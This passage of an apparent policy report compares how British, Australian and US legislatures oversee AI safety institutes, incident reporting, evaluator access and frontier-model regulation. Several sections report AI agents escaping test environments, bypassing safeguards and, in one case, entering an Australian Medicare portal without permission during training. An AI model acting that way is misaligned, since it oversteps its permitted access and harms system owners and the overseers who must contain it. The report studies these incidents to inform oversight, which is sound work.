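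Three more gaps limit what outsiders can find out before a release. The institute has no legal right of access to models, nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims, and developers need not produce safety evidence before putting a high-risk system into use. Closing only one gap would not achieve much, because a developer could still write a long safety report that nobody checked, or give testers access to a model but withhold the records they needed to understand it. The committee therefore proposed that developers of designated high-risk systems should have to substantiate their claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and reassess a system after any important change to its abilities, safeguards or use.

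The committee also found that developers have no general duty to report incidents and near misses, and that existing arrangements for reporting are fragmented. Near misses matter because they are usually more common than disasters and can reveal the same weakness. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of flights that landed safely after something went wrong. An AI developer has less reason to volunteer such a report if its competitors do not.

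The strongest new evidence concerns what companies do with their models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It therefore identifies a gap in the controls on training, testing, containment and companies' internal use of their own models.

The committee also identified a gap in the state's power to stop a developer. Its proposed AI Safety and Security Bill would let a regulator pause high-risk training and tests, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks could not be controlled. Suspending a service would probably be easier than pausing training, because most leading developers train their models abroad but want British customers.

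Even that power fails once a developer has published a model's files, because nobody can recall them. The committee wanted stronger safeguards for such releases, and was particularly concerned about the growing number of open-weight models (those whose files anyone may download) from Chinese developers. These models are cheap and easy to adopt, so British companies may come to depend on them. The evidence for this gap is sound, but it is the gap a British law can do least about, because a regulator could stop a British developer from publishing a dangerous model but could not stop a Chinese developer.

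The ninth gap concerns liability and redress. The committee wanted ministers to clarify who is responsible at each stage of the supply chain and to give injured people a way to obtain a remedy, a position similar to that of the human rights committee. The tenth gap concerns whistleblowers.

MPs did not think one bill could deal with all of this. They proposed combining targeted rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty is meant to cover dangers that no rule yet covers, but its requirements would be less certain than a rule's, and courts might take years to settle them. The convention would address models developed abroad. The committee asked ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20,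 and insisted that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

The committee also argues that safeguards would help the economy because people and small businesses will adopt AI more readily if they trust it. Members used estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. They calculated that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure corresponds to the top of the range, and the bottom would give something closer to £120 billion. The argument about trust is plausible, but these figures estimate what AI might contribute and do not measure how much the safeguards would add.

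### Protection for whistleblowers

The business committee asked for protected channels through which company staff could report concerns, though it gave the subject only about a page. Staff may be the first people outside management to know that a safety test went badly or that managers ignored a warning, but the former employees who appeared in October said that colleagues had good reasons to keep quiet.

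Since the 1990s, British law has forbidden employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing in approved ways, and a contract cannot remove that protection. The categories include breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety. An AI researcher may still struggle to fit a concern into them. Developers have few legal duties specific to the safety of frontier models, so a company that ignores its own published safety policy may not be breaking the law. The researcher would then have to argue that the model was likely to endanger somebody, which is difficult if the danger depends on what the next version can do.

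The proposed bill would help with this even without provisions on whistleblowers. If developers had to report incidents and give accurate evidence to testers, an employee who saw managers conceal an incident would have a definite breach to report.

Money is a harder problem, because employees of AI companies often hold shares that could be worth far more than their salaries, and they may fear losing them. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. Parliament could forbid such terms for employees in Britain, but it could do much less for those in California, where many of the best-informed employees work.

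A protected channel also needs someone who can understand the report. An employee might have to describe an unreleased model in technical detail, and a general complaints office would not be able to tell whether the warning was serious. The institute has scientists who could, but an employee may hesitate to approach them because they depend on the employer's goodwill for access to its models.

### New facts and different ideas of harm

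The publication dates help explain why the committees disagree. The Lords and science committees reported within four months of each other in 2024, when much the same models were available to examine. The human rights and business committees reported about nine weeks apart in 2026. New facts may therefore explain differences between the 2024 and 2026 reports, but differences between reports from the same year are more likely to reflect different ideas of harm. This is only a rough guide, because the election changed the membership of the Commons and the human rights committee took most of its evidence before the July incidents.

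Events since 2024 best explain the business committee's interest in training and testing. In 2024 the science committee mainly worried that the institute could not examine models before release. By November 2026, AI agents had attacked outside organisations during developers' own tests, which gave MPs a reason to regulate an earlier stage. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* connects the July incident to the human rights committee's concern that AI could spread harm beyond human control.

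It is less clear whether the Lords committee's forecasts were right. The three-year forecast period runs until February 2027, and the 2026 incidents were serious but not the mass-casualty catastrophe that peers thought unlikely. The incidents also did not settle whether AI threatens human existence. Events in 2026 do support two concerns in the committee's report, which many readers took as a call to worry less. The incidents bear out its doubts about relying on voluntary commitments, and its fear of dependence on foreign companies looks better founded since the White House asked American developers to keep new models from British testers.

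The two 2026 committees differ more over what should count as a harm. If a shop used facial recognition to identify every customer without asking them, the human rights committee would see a threat to privacy, even if the software were accurate, secure and under control. A regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities might find nothing wrong. If an agent escaped from a test and was caught before it damaged anything, the business committee would want the developer to report it, even though nobody's rights may have been breached.

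Their proposals overlap, since the business committee's report has a chapter on digital rights and the human rights committee wants some kind of limit on very powerful AI. But a bill must state which systems it covers, and the committees differ on this. The human rights committee's approach would cover even a simple program if an employer used it to dismiss people, whereas the business committee focused mainly on frontier models, including those no customer has used yet. A bill that covered only the most capable models would leave out much of the software behind the human rights committee's examples.

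## What did Australia's inquiries find and propose?

Australian parliamentary committees have taken two approaches to deciding which AI systems a law should cover. In 2024, a Senate committee proposed a single law for all high-risk uses of AI, even those that rely on ordinary software. In 2026, a joint committee gave priority to the developers of frontier models. By then, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website, and OpenAI had taken months to notice and report it.

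### The Senate inquiry of 2024

The Senate, Australia's elected upper house, set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Australian select committees are temporary and normally end once they have reported. The committee published an interim report in October, mainly about elections, and a final report with 13 recommendations in November. The government did not formally respond until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

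In September 2024 the industry department published three options for making safety requirements compulsory in high-risk settings. Parliament could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law that other laws would follow, or pass a single act for the whole economy. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), the senators recommended the single act. They wanted it to define high-risk uses by general principles and include an explicitly incomplete list of examples. Companies could use the list to see whether the rules applied to them, and the principles would cover uses nobody had foreseen when Parliament passed the law.

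The third recommendation, which was more contentious, was to include general-purpose models on the list. This would have placed duties on developers before any customer had decided how to use their models. The committee said these developers should meet higher standards of testing, transparency and accountability, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

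The committee's reasons were its concerns about how widely Australians might use the models, the developers' market power, their use of copyrighted work and personal information, and "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions on these topics". Wide use is a good reason to test a model carefully, but companies' conduct is a weaker reason to call a whole class of technology high-risk, because the label would also apply to a small university model whose developers had answered every question.

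Most of the other recommendations were about how AI affects people in ordinary life. The senators wanted the high-risk list to include systems that affect workers' rights, and workplace safety law to cover the risks of AI. They had heard that employers were already using AI to plan, manage and monitor their workforces. They also called for developers to disclose and pay for the copyrighted work they use in training, and for clearer rules on automated decisions by government.

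The committee's two members from the Coalition, the main opposition alliance, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds called governing AI one of the century's greatest public policy challenges. They accepted that a policy should protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions, but said it should not get in the way of the opportunities AI offers. They shared many of the majority's concerns and differed mainly on how much regulation the economy could bear. A law on the majority's model would have applied to employers, banks and hospitals as well as a few American developers, so the possible cost to business was a serious objection.

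### A call for a permanent committee

In March 2025 the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which examines how federal bodies spend money much as the Public Accounts Committee does in Britain, reported on AI in the public service. Its chair, Linda Burney, said the rules for officials had to let them assess both the promise of AI and its "inherent and significant risks", according to the Department of the House of Representatives' *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* (2025). The committee wanted the rules to cover risks such as poor data, errors in identifying people from their faces or voices, and dependence on foreign suppliers.

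Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* also proposes a statutory Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, to give Parliament "effective and continuous" oversight of the adoption of these systems. The public accounts committee, which made the recommendation, works under a 1951 act itself and so knew the advantages of this arrangement. An act would set out the new committee's functions, and a government that disliked its questions would have to persuade Parliament to change the law. The committee's staff could also follow a subject for years, whereas a select committee disbands after reporting, when its members are only beginning to understand the subject.

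The recommendation mainly concerned AI adoption, so the proposed committee's functions would have needed careful drafting to also cover how developers train their models. Parliament had not created such a committee when AI became urgent in 2026, so it had to set up another temporary one.

### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government announced the Australian AISI in November 2025, two years after Britain founded its institute, and planned to open it early in 2026. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its job is to monitor and test new AI systems, share what it learns about their risks, and advise ministers and existing regulators. Like UK AISI, it has no power to stop the release of an AI system.

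In the National AI Plan of December 2025, ministers committed A$29.9 million (roughly US$20 million) to setting up Australia's AI safety institute. UK AISI appears to spend about US$80 million a year. An institute the size of Australia's cannot examine every frontier model thoroughly on its own, so the agreement it signed with UK AISI in May 2026 matters more to Australia than to Britain. This limit also helps explain why the joint committee later wanted to rely on tests done abroad.

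Senators can question officials about the institute at estimates hearings, public sessions held several times a year at which Senate committees examine departments' spending. A senator may ask about almost anything connected with a department's operations or finances, including how many people work in a small unit and what they have done. Officials who do not know the answer can take the question "on notice" and reply in writing. They do not have to give opinions on government policy, so a senator could ask how often a developer had refused the institute access but could not make an official say whether access should be compulsory.

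In Britain, MPs waited about three months to question the director of UK AISI. Australia's estimates hearings make such a delay less likely, because the department must send officials whether or not a committee is conducting an inquiry into AI. But senators may not ask good questions about a small institute, because they must also cover the industry department's other work, such as critical minerals and space, on the same day.

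### The portal and the new committee

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a web portal run by Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits and health rebates. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was one of several experimental models that accessed government websites without permission while OpenAI was training them, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which summarises an ABC report. *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a breach of the nation's healthcare system, which suggests more than entry to a statistics portal. The government still had good reason to object.

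*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Australian public knew nothing about the incident when both houses of the federal Parliament agreed on 20 August to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) claimed credit for the opposition, welcoming the government's support for "the Opposition's initiative", and described AI as a moral, strategic and economic challenge. The Coalition had opposed the majority in 2024 but now wanted Parliament to take a leading part.

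The committee had to cover 14 terms of reference and report by 30 November. The public had until 14 September to send in evidence. A petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp said that this allowed only 16 working days, and that Labor and the Coalition dominated the committee and had probably settled its findings already. The petition offered no proof of a deal, but its complaint about time was fair, because the Senate committee had taken eight months over a similar range of subjects in 2024.

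OpenAI's intrusion became public in September, a few weeks after the committee began work. Members who had planned to study jobs, data centres and copyright now had a security incident to investigate, and could question the company responsible.

### The October hearings

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave evidence early in October. He repeated the company's apology and said it had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it should not. According to Xinhua, he also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents in Australia. Neither the committee nor the Australian AISI could check how well the new monitoring worked unless OpenAI agreed.

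In *The Guardian* on 7 October, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called it "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the committee's deputy chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions, according to Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*. Duniam had a point, since committees depend on specialists for technical help. But the committee was responsible for preparing for its most important witness, and it could have asked specialists for questions before Kwon appeared.

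Darcie Newland expressed similar doubts in an opinion article in The Point's *AI Select Committee*, on a site run by the Australia Institute think tank. The headline was a question about whether the proceedings were scrutiny "or a corporate sales pitch".

### The letter of 12 October

The committee advised the government before issuing its final report. On 12 October its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Duniam signed a letter to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. They recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents to the government. Developers using frontier models or agents in Australia would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines.

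In their letter, Briskey and Duniam also asked for an immediate review of how government data is protected, especially sensitive personal and national security information, and for monitoring of the risk that AI could help someone develop biological weapons. The Senate committee's recommendations had concentrated on how companies and employers used AI, while the letter also covered the possibility that public bodies could be targets.

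Another recommendation was to allow companies to train frontier models in Australia only if they first agreed to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, early access to new models. This condition gives the government leverage only over companies that want to train there. Even if OpenAI had declined to build anything in Australia, its agent could still have reached the Medicare portal over the internet.

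The letter caused an argument about the committee's independence. *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), an AAP report in The Queenslander, said that the government was accused of vetting the letter and that one senator was worried about interference. Ministers may reasonably correct a factual error or remove a secret from a committee's draft, but if they had a say in the recommendations, readers could not treat the letter as independent advice.

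### The rapid review and the new regulator

While the committee took evidence, officials led by the prime minister's department were reviewing the OpenAI incident. Ministers released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them. They called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

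The reviewers said the government should consider requiring developers to report events such as misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend, and cyber incidents caused by agents, within a fixed time. This would be broader than the usual data breach rules, which apply when somebody loses or exposes personal information.

They also recommended considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. Computer crimes generally depend on a person's knowledge or intention, and both are hard to show when a company's AI agent breaks into a website without instructions. A new offence might instead punish a company for ignoring an obvious danger. The government has accepted the recommendation, but only to consider changes, so it could still decide against a new offence.

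On the same day, Albanese and three other ministers announced that they would legislate for compulsory safety and security protections as part of a wider set of Australian AI Standards. A new regulator, separate from the Australian AISI, would enforce them with "significant penalties". The institute would work with the regulator and provide technical expertise. The protections would apply to every frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia, wherever it was based.

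The ministers announced six duties but published no draft bill. Piper Alderman has identified several of the questions in the table, and the rest arise because the announcement was brief.

| What a company would have to do | What the legislation must settle |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | How the regulator would inspect work done abroad |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | What makes a risk serious |
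| Allow independent evaluation of its models | How much evaluators may see, and how to protect trade secrets |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | What counts as an incident, and how many hours or days a company has |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Whether the regulator can reject a weak framework |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Who updates them, and how much notice companies get |

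The legislation must also define a frontier AI company. Ministers described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Read literally, that description would stop covering a model as soon as a better one appeared, even if the older model could still help someone attack a hospital.

A bill could instead base its threshold on the computing used to train a model. Regulators can measure this before anyone tests the model, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing. A capability test would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to run it even on models that might turn out to be exempt. A revenue threshold would be simple to apply and would spare small firms, but it could miss a new company with a dangerous model and few customers.

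### How the final report would make evaluation work

The joint committee released its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, later that month. Dynamic Business covered it on 24 November in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the report makes 46 recommendations and fills in some of the detail missing from the government's announcement.

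The committee envisages evaluators who work inside a developer and have "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. They could watch a training run and read the logs. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal during training, so an evaluator working there might have noticed, though OpenAI's own staff had the same access and took months to identify the problem.

Evaluators' independence would depend on who chose and paid them. If the company did both, evaluators would have reason to avoid offending it. If the government did, the company might worry that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would learn its secrets. A law could require companies to pay into a common fund and let the regulator appoint the evaluators, but there would still be a shortage of qualified people without ties to the industry.

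Most frontier training takes place outside Australia. The committee suggests that developers training abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related bodies. This would spare companies from repeating similar tests in each country.

Relying on foreign institutes would also make Australian safety depend on access that those institutes can lose, as UK AISI briefly did in 2026. Even when a foreign institute completes its tests, it may not produce the decision a regulator needs. UK AISI does not approve or reject models, so Australian officials would have to decide whether its findings were good enough, and they would need to see the underlying evidence as well as the summary. If the foreign institute had tested only a finished model, its work would be a poor substitute for that of an evaluator who had followed the training.

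### Deadlines and protected reports

The report also calls for clear deadlines for reporting incidents. Australia already has a comparable rule for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. Many businesses that pay a ransom must tell the government within 72 hours. An AI incident may be harder to date than a payment, because a company may not know for weeks that its agent has entered somebody else's system.

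That difference matters in the Medicare case because OpenAI was slow both to identify the problem and to inform the government. A deadline that began when the company discovered the intrusion would have shortened only the second delay, and might give companies a reason not to look too closely. For the deadline to work, the committee's other recommendation, that frontier developers actively monitor risks, is therefore also needed. A regulator could then penalise a developer for not keeping the records or alarms that would have shown it what its agent was doing.

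Companies will be reluctant to report promptly if their reports can be used as evidence against them. The committee therefore proposes extending "limited-use protections". Since 2024, Australian law has restricted what the government may do with information that a company gives its cyber security authorities about an attack. In October the committee wanted similar protection for AI companies that voluntarily disclosed unauthorised activity. Its final report extends this protection to information that companies are required to give certain authorities. Regulators could not use that information to impose a penalty, but they could investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found.

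The protection is sensible if the government most needs early warning. A water company warned within hours can disconnect a system, but it gains little from learning years later that the developer has paid a fine. Proving that an investigation was independent would be difficult. Once the regulator knows from a report which server to examine and for what day, the company's lawyers will argue that everything the regulator finds there comes from the report. Parliament would have to state clearly that a company's original records remain usable even if the company has described them in a report. It should probably also remove the protection from companies that report late or lie.

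The government's announcement did not mention such protections, but the government accepted the rapid review's separate recommendation to explore them for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities.

### A standing committee and more money

The joint committee also recommended a standing parliamentary committee on AI that would outlast the select committee. In October its members had said that such a body should monitor AI and quickly review new regulation when needed. This resembles the public accounts committee's 2025 proposal, but the standing committee could be easier to end because Parliament can create it by resolution, without an act, and a new Parliament can decide not to renew it. Its main advantage is that the two houses could set it up in a day.

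A permanent committee would be useful because much of the proposed system depends on later decisions. Ministers or the regulator will update standards, choose thresholds and decide which foreign tests to accept. Committee members who followed those decisions could notice if a deadline became longer or an exemption broader. The same senators could also do this at estimates hearings if they had time.

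The committee also wants more funding for the Australian AISI. The institute would have to advise a regulator, assess results from abroad and perhaps examine models trained in Australia, all of which go beyond the work ministers first funded.

The committee was less precise about paying for Australia's own AI research. It heard that export controls and suppliers' decisions can limit access to foreign models and hardware, even from close allies. Its recommendations include helping Australians adapt models whose files are publicly available, and considering whether big data centres should reserve some computing capacity for public purposes. The Australian Academy of Science welcomed this in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* but said the report offered no concrete way to pay for enough capacity. The academy proposed a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre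 operators.

### Senator Pocock's dissent

On copyright, the majority said that creators must keep control of their work and be paid when developers use it for training. It recommended an easier way for creators to collect that money, strong penalties for companies that broke the rules, and more openness about training data. It also said that a company training AI in Australia should have to negotiate a commercial deal where the rights holder was easy to identify, but it did not expressly say that developers must get permission first. David Pocock, an independent senator, wrote a long dissenting report.

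Pocock thinks a company must get permission before using a work. He opposes "opt-out" systems, in which a company may use a work unless its owner objects, and wants no change to copyright law for three years while the authorities enforce the existing protections. Requiring permission would let a novelist refuse or ask for more money, whereas a payment scheme might give her a few dollars for a book she never wanted a company to use.

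Pocock's position better fulfils the majority's own statement that creators must keep control. But it is harder to apply to millions of small works whose owners are difficult to find, and those owners might gain more from a payment scheme than from a right they cannot afford to enforce. Neither approach deals fully with models that companies train abroad. AI companies already see Australian copyright law as an obstacle to training in the country. If stricter terms kept them away, they would also avoid the early-access condition that the committee wanted for the Signals Directorate.

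### What the frontier rules leave out

The duties announced on 10 November apply only to frontier AI companies, so most Australian organisations that use AI would have no new obligations. Yet ordinary software has harmed many Australians. Between 2015 and 2019 the federal government ran a scheme known as Robodebt, which compared welfare payments with averaged income figures and wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people for repayment. The calculation was simple arithmetic, so a test for dangerous capabilities would have found nothing. The Senate committee had such schemes in mind in 2024 when it asked for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services.

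The joint committee's report addresses these harms. It covers workplace monitoring, government decisions, labels on AI-generated content, and chatbots that give legal, financial or mental health advice. It also calls for a risk-based framework for AI systems generally, with penalties. The criticism of a narrow frontier focus therefore applies more to the government's announcement than to the report. New transparency requirements for automated decisions begin on 10 December 2026 and will give some further protection, though telling people that a computer made a decision does not ensure that the decision was fair.

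Ministers can reasonably deal with frontier companies first, because there are few of them and one company's AI agent has already entered a government website. Ministers have also said the AI Standards legislation will cover other policy areas. The Senate committee's proposal would have required them to write rules for thousands of businesses at once, which is slower and more likely to go wrong. But the 2024 recommendations are still more useful to a worker whom software has unfairly marked for dismissal, because an evaluator at OpenAI would not help her.

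## How does the US Congress oversee the federal AI testing centre?

Congress has more power over the US centre than Parliament has over UK AISI. It decides the centre's budget, could set its duties in law, and can order officials to testify. But by early December 2026 it had not passed an act establishing the centre. The executive had renamed the centre twice, removed a director after four days and stopped it publishing its assessments of models, none of which required a vote in Congress.

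### What Congress can and cannot do

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee write the laws that govern NIST, and the appropriations committees decide how much it can spend.

Congressional committees can rewrite bills and send them to the full House or Senate for a vote, whereas British select committees can only recommend laws. Most congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. These apply to the developers based in California, where British committees have no authority. Subpoenas work less well against the executive branch, because if Congress holds an official in contempt for defying one, the Justice Department, which answers to the president,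 decides whether to prosecute. The majority party normally controls subpoenas, so the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after the July incidents could only ask for answers.

The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, so members of the president's party do not depend on him for ministerial jobs the way ambitious MPs depend on the prime minister. The disadvantage is that nobody in Congress has to answer for the centre, as Kanishka Narayan does for UK AISI in the Commons. The commerce secretary appears when a committee invites or compels him.

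The administration also has no general duty to reply to a committee's report. A House task force on AI came closer to a British inquiry than most congressional work on the subject. It had 24 members from both parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Its chair, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, sponsored a bill to put the centre into law, which builds on the task force's recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The lack of a formal response matters less to legislators who can draft a law themselves, though they still have to get it passed.

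### The letter of December 2023

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. By mid-December, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties were questioning its plans. In a letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, they said NIST intended to fund outside research on AI safety but had not explained how it would choose the recipients.

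They also worried about the quality of AI safety research. Much of it, they wrote, cited other work from the same community and had not gone through the criticism by outside experts that normally improves scientific papers. They expected NIST to apply its usual standards of merit and openness, and asked for a briefing.

It was sensible to ask this question so early, because outside researchers who design a test for dangerous abilities also influence what the government counts as dangerous, and a small group of like-minded people could share blind spots. The members did not need to test a model themselves to judge whether NIST was holding a fair competition. Congress's concern has since shifted from who advises the centre towards who gives it orders.

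### Three names in three years

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST uses the new name on its web page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In May 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of a related group of about 280 outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

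NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the centre's current name. The name was in use by 12 October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on the centre. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the centre still examines ordinary commercial models.

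NIST lists six tasks for it:

- help to develop guidelines and voluntary standards for security;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, especially cyber, biological and chemical ones;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries;
- look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
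- represent American interests abroad, including against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The last task has no obvious connection to testing. Officials who must persuade other countries not to regulate American companies may find it awkward to publish evidence that an American model is dangerous.

The centre's work has changed less than its name. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, and said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often voluntarily provided versions with reduced safeguards.

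### How much money the centre has

Congress can direct funds to the centre even though it is a small office inside a large agency. The explanatory statement that accompanied the spending act for fiscal 2026 allows "up to $10,000,000" for work through the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. A clause in the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement effect over how agencies divide their money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reports a budget of $10 million a year, which matches the maximum in the statement, though NIST could spend less.

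Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. This brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

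Members of Congress knew that $10 million was too little when they approved it. On 14 January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House Science subcommittee that the centre would benefit from more resources. Obernolte suggested that it needed nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Senate passed the spending act the next day. The appropriators had already set the amount, and the members who oversee the centre's work do not control its funding.

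The House's spending bill for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's main research budget by $119 million to $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Scott Franklin, a Republican, has said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that he is securing extra money for the centre in the same process. Even if he succeeds, the NIST laboratories that the centre relies on for some of its work may have less to spend.

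### Who controls its findings

The centre had three leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, became acting director.

Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press says that in August Congress began asking why, and describes the centre as having stopped publishing research. That description is slightly too broad, because NIST has since announced guidance, under the centre's newest name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. In late November the centre's page still featured its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model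 released on 16 June. The halt therefore seems to apply to results for particular models, which legislators would most need to find out whether American companies were releasing dangerous products.

The White House has also taken a closer interest in the staff. On 12 October CNA, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

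Scientists who work near the president's advisers may have a better chance of being heard. The centre apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos model shortly before the government ordered the company to cut off foreign users in June, but according to Transformer the results had little influence on the decision. A White House official gave The Information a similar reason, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to suit the technology industry. The president can receive the centre's advice without his staff controlling what the public sees.

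Congress can still question the people in charge, Kratsios and Cairncross, who hold Senate-confirmed posts. Kratsios testified in January. Other White House advisers often decline to testify, claiming that the president is entitled to confidential advice. The 2026 spending deal also restricts agency reorganisations and requires 45 days' notice of staff cuts and other personnel actions. An informal reporting line may have been attractive partly because it is less likely to trigger these rules, though neither the Associated Press nor CNA reports that as the motive.

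### Attempts to put the centre into law

Committees in both chambers approved bills for the centre in 2024. The House Science Committee backed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act by voice vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. MeriTalk reports that the Senate Commerce Committee did the same with an early version of the Future of AI Innovation Act. Neither became law, so both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

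Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced the second bill in February 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would make the centre's mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The centre could assess AI systems using public information or information developers chose to provide. The bill would give it 17 functions, from studying cyber-attacks to listing occupations for which workers should train. A centre with $10 million would struggle to do all of these well, and a director who wanted to avoid testing frontier models could fill the centre's time with its other functions.

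Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) focuses more closely on testing. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST and require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months. Evaluations, whether classified or unclassified, would be voluntary for developers. The bill expressly denies the director any power to regulate or enforce.

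The bill would guarantee the centre's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might have helped in June, when the centre had evidence but little influence. The bill would not stop a commerce secretary from dismissing a director over unwelcome assessments.

The director "may" release an evaluation but would not have to, so the centre could lawfully remain silent, as it has since June. The centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These restrictions would encourage companies to cooperate, but a state regulator could learn of a serious flaw from the centre and be unable to act on that information.

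Each year the commerce secretary would have to report to the two committees that oversee NIST on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that might affect national security. This is more than the law requires UK AISI to report to Parliament. The secretary would not have to report which developers had refused an evaluation, although a committee could ask. The bill exempts companies' material from freedom of information law, but that law does not entitle officials to withhold documents from Congress.

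The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Authorisation permits Congress to spend money but does not provide it, so the appropriators could still give the centre half that amount. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources gave another reason, which was that a House rule capped the bill at $20 million. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 specially recruited technical experts. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the argument to endanger the bill.

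The act would expire five years after becoming law, although it authorises funding until September 2032. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end nine months before its funding authorisation. An expiry date forces Congress to review the centre, but it also lets a future opponent close it by doing nothing.

### Making tests compulsory

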